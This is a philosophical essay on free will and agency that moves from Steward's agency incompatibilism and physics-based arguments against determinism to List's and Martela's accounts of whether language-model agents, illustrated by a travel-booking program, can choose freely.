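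Christos Douskos found a different problem, unrelated to determinism. Steward wants to count absent-minded movements, such as fiddling with jewellery, as actions, and had proposed that they qualify because the person could bring them under intentional control at any moment. Douskos pointed out that breathing would then qualify too, since people can hold their breath or breathe more slowly. Steward agrees that breathing is not normally an action and that her criterion fails. She now thinks that a person who taps along to music is already controlling the movement, without intending to. The table compares tapping with breathing and a tremor.

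| Movement | Could the person control it at will? | Is the person already controlling it? | Is it an action, in Steward's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand tremor caused by Parkinson's disease | No | No | No |
| Ordinary breathing | Yes | No | No |
| Absent-minded tapping to music | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asking whether the person is already controlling the movement gives the right answer in all three cases. Asking only whether they could control it gives the wrong answer about breathing. Steward suggests that movements can be "meant" without being intended, but she has not yet worked out what this involves. Whatever it involves, ongoing control seems to explain these cases without reference to determinism. For example, the person's taps follow the beat and change when the music does. Compatibilists can therefore use the same distinction, so Steward needs a separate argument that control must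 also be undetermined.

### Calling a detour planned

Researchers who study animal cognition describe detours like Portia's as planned without first asking whether determinism is true. As Buckareff explains, Steward denies that only physics could answer that question. She thinks we already have good reason to believe that determinism is false, because we know that animals act. If she is right, a film of a spider choosing a walkway is evidence about the laws of nature.

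Such a researcher could move the prey from one walkway to the other and check whether the spider's route changed with it. If it did, the route would depend on what the spider saw from the perch. If the spider completed the detour without seeing the prey again, it would probably be using information it had retained. But, as with Priya's button press, the researcher could not rewind the world to see whether the result would be different.

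A researcher can use a testable definition of planning, under which an animal plans a detour if it uses information about a goal to select a route before following it. Compatibilists and most incompatibilists can accept this definition. An agency incompatibilist could accept every experimental result, but would have to add that a spider whose past determined its route did not really plan it, a difference the researcher could not detect.

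Reid reports another of Steward's arguments, based on complexity. A complex algorithm would probably be enough to predict what a single-celled organism does, but predicting more complex organisms would require vastly more complex algorithms with ever more adjustments, so it makes better sense to explain their behaviour in terms of agency. This is a good reason to mention what a spider sees and wants when explaining its behaviour, but not a reason to think that the behaviour is undetermined. We explain why a kettle boils by mentioning its temperature, without tracking every molecule, and that explanation is just as good if the molecules move deterministically.

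### Whether physics has refuted determinism

The dispute may seem pointless if our world is not deterministic. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that physics provides no good evidence for determinism and a lot of evidence against it. They also reject the more modest view that quantum events are undetermined but make no difference to brains. They call arguments for that view "Las Vegas arguments" because they are meant to show that what happens in the quantum realm stays there.

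Part of their case concerns chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until they change the outcome completely:

1. A finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information.
2. An exact value for a physical quantity, with infinitely many decimal places, would contain an infinite amount.
3. So physical quantities do not have exact values.
4. The future of a chaotic system depends on decimal places that, by step 3, do not exist.
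5. So the present state of a chaotic system and the laws of nature do not fix its future.

They think brains are chaotic in this way, and that indeterminism is therefore present throughout them, rather than only in occasional random interruptions of a deterministic process. They call this "pervasive indefiniteness".

Their case against determinism is weaker than they suggest. Step 2 assumes that having an exact position is the same as storing all the digits that describe it, which a determinist can deny. They also say that John Bell's theorem seems to rule out hidden variables, but it rules out only *local* ones, which exclude instantaneous influences between distant particles. David Bohm's deterministic interpretation allows such influences, so it survives. They dismiss the many-worlds theory mainly because they see no reason to take it seriously. Physics therefore allows indeterminism but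 doesn't establish it.

Potter and colleagues propose that philosophers ask where control comes from instead of where freedom comes from. In their view, many futures are always physically possible, and an agent achieves control by preventing all but the one it wants. This question is useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Compatibilism can be true or false whether or not our world is deterministic. Having many possible futures also cannot distinguish agents from other things, because storms have them too. We would still need to explain what makes Portia's step the spider's own doing, and compatibilists, event-causal libertarians and Steward would explain it differently.

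Their question also raises a problem for Steward. They say that the present state of a system limits its near future more than its distant future. A spider with good control of its legs would limit its near future further, because its legs would be very unlikely to do anything but carry it towards the prey. Steward needs it to remain possible, right up to the moment of stepping, that the spider will not step. Indefiniteness may keep this possibility from disappearing entirely, but it shrinks as the spider's control improves.

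### A law of the agent's own

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) presents a model of "agent determinism", in which a higher-level law belonging to the agent helps determine what the agent does. This approach is the opposite of looking for an open future.

The model has to overcome a familiar difficulty. A higher-level property "supervenes" on a lower level if it cannot change unless the lower level changes, as the temperature of a gas cannot change unless its molecules do. If beliefs and desires merely supervene on neural activity, the laws of neural activity seem to do all the work. Ohmura and colleagues therefore add something that does not supervene on the lower level, which is a code that specifies an equation for the system to satisfy. Leaving out some variables, the model consists of two laws:

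- *x*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*x*ₜ, error). The lower-level state *x* changes so as to reduce the error, which measures how far the system is from satisfying the equation.
- *c*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*c*ₜ). The code *c*, which specifies the equation, changes according to a law of its own.

A small example shows how the second law can affect the first. Let the operation X double a number, and let Y add *y* to it, where *y* is part of the lower-level state. Suppose the code requires that the order of the operations make no difference. Starting with 3, adding and then doubling gives 6 + 2*y*, while doubling and then adding gives 6 + *y*. The error is the difference, *y*, so the lower level reduces *y* towards 0. Now suppose the code changes and requires X and Y to give the same result. Doubling 3 gives 6 and adding *y* gives 3 + *y*, so the change in the code makes the lower level raise *y* towards 3.

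Ohmura and colleagues say that the law *P* plays the role of the "I" that starts an action. They argue that without *P*, the higher level would have no effects of its own. They stress that the system breaks no physical law, even though the lower-level laws alone do not determine what it does.

But the two laws together determine what the agent does, because they allow only one next state given the complete state of the system and its inputs. If the system is physical, something physical must store the code and carry out *P*, and in a deterministic world the distant past and the laws of nature fix how that thing behaves. The consequence argument therefore applies to this agent as well as to Maria. Christian List has suggested that an agent can have several options at a higher level of description even if physics is deterministic, but *P* leaves this agent only one option at that level too.

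Steward might respond as she does to Boxer, who had suggested that "laws of character", together with a person's circumstances, might determine what the person does. Steward has no objection if these laws merely describe a pattern that emerges from the person's actions. But she thinks that if they were fixed before the person's birth and determined what the person would do in every situation, they would leave the person nothing to settle. A law *P* that was in place from the start would be of this second kind. Pereboom could add that neuroscientists might have installed it in Plum. The dispute is then about what makes a law the agent's own, which is similar to the question of ownership in Fischer and Ravizza's theory.

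The model offers compatibilists a way to give the agent a distinct role without relying on chance, but it would be harder to use in research on animals. To find out whether Portia has a law of this kind, researchers would have to identify the code in its nervous system and change it without directly changing anything else. Ohmura and colleagues say it is still unclear how to do this in a real brain.

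## Computer programs that choose

Programmers can copy the complete state of a computer program and run it again, which researchers cannot do with a spider's brain. This makes programs a useful test case, because we can check whether the same starting point always leads to the same choice.

Suppose a travel program books Omar's journeys using a language model, which produces text by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. For tomorrow's trip, it gives "train" a probability of 75 per cent and "bus" 25 per cent. It picks between them using a random number, which programs usually calculate from a starting number called a "seed". A simple rule would be to multiply the seed by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. Remainders from 0 to 11 would mean "train" and those from 12 to 15 would mean "bus".

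- Seed 7 gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the program books the train.
- Seed 5 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 12, so it books the bus.

If Omar restores the program's earlier state and runs it again with seed 7 and the same input, it will book the train again. As long as the hardware works as designed, the program's state, seed and input determine which booking it makes. A faulty chip could still interrupt the program. Determinism is a broader thesis about the whole world.

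### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List thinks a program like this could still have free will. According to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency.* It acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* There are different courses of action it could take.
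- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the relevant state it would not have performed the action, and with that state it would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances.

List decides whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he gives the example of two taxi drivers who take him to different stations on different days. A physical description of both trips would be enormously complicated and would hardly reveal what they had in common. It is much easier to say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

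A thermostat fails this test because we can explain it well as a mechanical device. A chess computer also fails, since we can describe it as a rule that assigns one move to each position. A language model is a harder case. Some critics call such models "stochastic parrots" that merely produce statistically likely text. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that accurate internal representations of the world could help a model predict text, so whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

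List treats explanatory success as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. If engineers found a simple mechanical explanation of Omar's program, List could therefore say that it had never been an agent, rather than that it had just stopped being one. But he also says that we could attribute free will to a system so complex that explaining it without goals and choices is practically infeasible. Such infeasibility depends partly on the engineers' skill, so it is weaker evidence about the program itself.

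### One state with two successors

The second condition seems the hardest for Omar's program to meet. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that a system can meet it even if each of its physical states determines the next. Suppose physical state *s*₁ always leads to *s*₃, and *s*₂ always leads to *s*₄. The "agent-level" state is a coarser description of only the agent's psychology and surroundings, so several physical states can realize the same agent-level state, as *s*₁ and *s*₂ do here.

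| | Run with seed 7 | Run with seed 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state before booking | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
| Physical state after booking | *s*₃ | *s*₄ |
| Agent-level state before booking | *A*: it has the goal of getting Omar to work, and information about trains and buses | *A* |
| Agent-level state after booking | *T*: it has booked the train | *B*: it has booked the bus |

In List's model, a level is deterministic if any two possible histories that are the same up to some time are also the same at all later times. The physical histories (*s*₁, *s*₃) and (*s*₂, *s*₄) differ from the start, so the physical level is deterministic. The agent-level histories (*A*, *T*) and (*A*, *B*) both start with *A* and then diverge, so the agent level is not deterministic. List calls an action "agentially possible" if it occurs in some possible history with the same agent-level past. In this sense, the program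 could have booked the bus even in the run where it booked the train.

Incompatibilists usually assume that if only one future is physically possible, only one action is possible for the agent. List calls this the "linking assumption" and rejects it. He thinks that to find out what an agent can do, we should consult our best theory of agents, not physics. He compares someone who looks for free will in physics with someone who denies that unemployment exists because it does not appear in quantum mechanics.

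A coarser description does not always create alternatives. If *s*₃ and *s*₄ were both states in which the program had booked the train, *A* would have only one successor. A coarser description can also remove alternatives, as List and Pivato (2015) note in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*. For example, the voltage in a chip may fluctuate by chance, but the digit stays the same as long as the voltage remains within the range that counts as a 1.

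The alternatives can also come from small differences in the input, without a seed. A language model that always picks the most probable word needs no random numbers, but it might respond differently to two requests that differ only by a comma. If both requests produce the same agent-level state, that state has two possible successors.

### Whether the alternatives are only ignorance

Kokko (2023) objects in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* that the world still allows only one of the options, and that we think otherwise only because our knowledge is limited. Anyone who sees that the seed is 7 can work out that Omar's program will book the train.

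List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, answers that both descriptions are correct, so a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. This is a good reply to the charge of ignorance, because even someone who knows the seed can see that state *A* is compatible with either booking. But the reply does not show that this is the kind of possibility free will requires. The program could not have booked the bus *after starting with seed 7*, and that is the possibility an incompatibilist is asking about.

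According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, the usual compatibilist replies deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and many philosophers find this unacceptable. List's model has a similar drawback. It keeps the laws and the agent-level past fixed, but the history in which the program books the bus begins with *s*₂ instead of *s*₁, so its physical past is different. List's position is therefore closer to David Lewis's than it first appears, since Lewis also accepted that if he had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different.

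Other critics argue that physical facts limit what agents can do, even if we describe agents in psychological terms. List has said that someone could refute him by showing that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agent level. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, takes up this challenge with a probabilistic model based on assumptions that List's own approach is committed to. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information can matter to what is possible for an agent.

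The seed raises the same worry, because if Omar asks whether the program can book a bus today, the fact that the seed is 7 seems relevant. List could reply that it is relevant only to what the program *will* do. His model gives a precise form to the old disagreement about which facts "can" depends on, but does not resolve it.

### Whether the alternatives are only luck

Kokko's other objection is that chance at the agent level reduces control. Even if the train is better than the bus by every standard the program uses, the program will still book the bus a quarter of the time. Kokko argues that if indeterminism affects a choice at all, it makes the agent less responsive to reasons, because the agent may do something else even when all its reasons favour one option.

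List uses a similar argument against relying on quantum physics. He thinks that if a random event in his brain led him to have coffee instead of tea, this would be luck and not control. He therefore has to explain why chance at the agent level is any better.

In *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, List and Rabinowicz (2014) also require the agent to intentionally endorse its choice and not merely pick an option. If a program can endorse a choice, Omar's program endorses the train. It could still book the bus, but that would not be a free choice. Kokko replies that an agent still lacks control if the whole process is indeterministic. In that case, endorsing the train would not prevent the program from booking the bus.

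Kokko suggests letting the agent's reasons determine its choice and placing the openness elsewhere in its psychology. For example, we could describe Omar's program as having two options before it compares them, with the comparison determining which one it books. This removes the luck, but the program now has alternatives only in a description that leaves out the comparison, and that is unlikely to convince an incompatibilist.

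List could also point out that an alternative need not be likely. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he thinks he could order alcohol. Similarly, a program that booked the worse option once in a million trips would respond to reasons almost perfectly. Kokko accepts that such a small chance would do no practical harm. But it would not help the program either, because it adds only a tiny risk of a mistake.

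### Voyager and an imaginary drone

List does not claim that any existing program has free will. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, does. He applies List's conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to carry out plans. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reprints the abstract of his 2025 paper, which discusses two examples:

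- *Voyager* is a real agent that plays the video game Minecraft.
- *Spitenik* is a fictitious assassin drone.

Martela argues that the only viable way to explain the programs' behaviour is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He concludes that they have "functional free will". He does not claim that they are conscious or have "physical free will", which would mean that their intentions altered physical chains of causes. He says in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that his conclusion applies broadly to current language-model agents.

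Two examples are a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion, especially since one of them is imaginary. We can give a fictional drone whatever intentions we like, but we would have to test whether Voyager's intentions guide what it does. We could change its goal and see whether its actions change to suit, then change irrelevant details and see whether it still pursues the same goal sensibly. Running Voyager repeatedly with the same seed would not provide this evidence, because a program without goals would also repeat itself.

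List thinks Martela's distinction between functional and physical free will could be misleading because it may suggest that the functional kind is inferior. In List's view, free will exists only at the agent level, so there is no physical kind that could be superior.

### Autonomy without free will

A 2026 critique by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that List's conditions describe only autonomy. It distinguishes three levels:

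1. *Functional autonomy.* A system pursues its goals flexibly without human intervention as it acts, but it cannot revise its ultimate goals.
2. *Strong free will.* It can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values. According to the critique, this requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, because a system without feelings cannot care about anything.
3. *Moral responsibility.* It is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons.

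The critique places all current AI systems at the first level and warns that attributing free will to them could let developers avoid blame by saying that the system made the decision. List and Martela can both answer this concern. List holds that moral responsibility requires moral agency as well as free will. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela compares AI to a dog that attacks a child. We may blame the dog, but its owner is still responsible. Martela thinks the main responsibility for an AI drone likewise remains with its developer.

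A more serious objection in the critique comes from the libertarian Robert Kane, who holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. If a developer gave Omar's program the goal of saving money, that goal did not originate with the program. The problem would remain even if the program could revise its goal. If it started booking more expensive journeys because it valued Omar's comfort, we could still ask where it got that value. Consciousness would not help either, since Professor Plum is conscious and Pereboom still denies that he is the source of his decision in the sense that blame requires. The critique therefore needs to explain how human beings escape the same regress.

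It also charges, mistakenly, that List treats higher-level descriptions as convenient summaries of physical processes, with no causal role of their own. List's third condition requires an agent's intentions to make a difference to what it does, and he explicitly rejects the view that only physical states can be causes.

### Replacing the seed

Some people may think that Omar's program fails to choose only because its random numbers are not truly random. Engineers could replace the seed with a device that detects radioactive decay. If David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, the booking would still be determined. If instead nothing determines when the atoms decay, the program might book the bus even if the past and the laws of nature were exactly the same.

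Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this kind of randomness makes a program's action undetermined but does not make the program its author. An action is free because it belongs to the agent, not because it is unpredictable. Most compatibilists and incompatibilists could agree with that. The table shows how each position would judge the two versions of the program.

| Position | Booking with a seed | Booking with an undetermined source |
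|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism based on reasons-responsiveness | Free only if the process is the program's own and responds to reasons | The same |
| List's theory | Free if the program is best explained as an agent that chooses and controls its actions | The same |
| Leeway incompatibilism | Not free, because the program could not have booked anything else | It might have booked something else, but this does not show that it was *able* to |
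| Event-causal libertarianism | Not free, because the booking was determined | Possibly free, if the program's reasons caused the booking in the right way |
| Source incompatibilism of Pereboom's kind | Not free, because causes beyond the program's control determined the booking | Not free, because the program did not control the chance event either |

For a leeway incompatibilist, chance is not enough for freedom, because perhaps nobody can control an undetermined outcome, such as whether a fair coin lands heads. The new device removes one obstacle to freedom, but the program may still be unable to choose between the train and the bus.

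An event-causal libertarian is the most likely to change her verdict. If she already accepts that the program has reasons and that they cause its bookings in the right way, the lack of indeterminism may be her only objection to calling it free. But the engineers could record the number that the device supplies, restore the program's earlier state and enter the number by hand. The program would go through the same steps and make the same booking. The libertarian would have to say that it may have chosen freely the first time but not the second, although only the source of the number differs.

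The libertarian could reply that the indeterminism must occur while the program weighs its reasons, not when it picks a number afterwards. Engineers could arrange this too, by using the device to vary the 75 and 25 per cent slightly, but it is hard to see how this would give the program more control over its booking. She could instead deny that programs have reasons, but she would then need an argument that doesn't depend on determinism.

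Keshet argues that a language model's output is like a thermometer's reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet also says that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern the model's behaviour. The model does not recognize reasons as reasons or commit itself to what it produces, so in Keshet's view it fails even compatibilist conditions for free will.

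This contrast is too sharp, because a statistical process can also be sensitive to reasons. If the train fare doubled and the program became much more likely to book the bus, it would be responding to a reason in Neil Levy's sense. Keshet's stronger requirement, that an agent understand its reasons as reasons, resembles the one Kalis and Schaubroeck set for having beliefs. A program might fail to meet Keshet's requirement whether its random numbers came from a seed or from a radioactive atom.

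### A map with agency as an axis

We could ask how much agency programs have instead of whether they are agents. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats cognition as a matter of degree and aims to compare cognitive systems without first agreeing on a definition. One of its maps has three axes: agency, computational complexity and the complexity of interactions between agents. Living things range widely along the agency axis, from minimal organisms to humans. Artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low, and a large gap separates them from the living things with the most agency.

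The gap depends on Solé and colleagues' definition of agency as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its surroundings so as to maintain itself over time. An animal that stops looking for food will die. People can pause, copy or restart a program without any loss to it, and they set its objectives.

They propose a formal measure as well. Let *V* be how far a system is from breaking down, and let its "policy" be the rule by which it selects actions. *J* is the total *V* that we can expect over a period if the system follows that policy:

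*J*(policy) = expected value of ∫ *V* d*t*

A system's agency is how strongly *J* depends on its policy. As a simplification, suppose *J* is the number of hours a system survives, up to ten. A hungry worm survives all ten hours if it moves towards food and only two if it moves away, so its policy changes *J* by eight. Omar's program survives all ten hours whether it books the train or the bus, so its policy makes no difference to *J*.

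This measure does not depend on determinism, since the policy can select actions deterministically or by chance. Replacing the seed with a radioactive source would not change the program's position on the axis. But the measure does not show how well something controls its choices. If Omar's program had to pay for its own computing with the money it saved on fares, and its owners would delete it when the money ran out, its bookings would affect its survival. By this measure its agency would increase, even if it compared fares exactly as before. Maria's decision about her job is a clear case of deciding, even though it may make little difference to how long she lives.

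Solé and colleagues could reply that they are measuring the agency of a whole system, not its control over a single decision. Maria stays alive through her own activity, and the program does not. That is a good reason to place her higher on their map, but we cannot use an axis that measures the agency of a whole system to define deciding. Other concepts of agency would place the program differently.

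| What agency requires | Where Omar's program would go |
|---|---|
| Maintaining oneself, as Solé and colleagues require | Low, because it would continue to exist whatever it booked |
| Acting on goals and beliefs, as List requires | Higher, if these best explain its bookings |
| Responding to reasons, in Levy's sense | Higher the more kinds of reason affect its bookings |
| Committing oneself to what one does, as Keshet requires | At the bottom |
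| Settling what the past left open, as Steward requires | At the bottom if it uses a seed |

The program's place depends on determinism only in the last row, and Steward would want more than a random device before moving the program up. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier recommends a narrower concept of an agent, as something that can have things "up to" it, and questions whether language models qualify. Compatibilists and incompatibilists understand "up to" differently, so this concept would leave the program's position uncertain.
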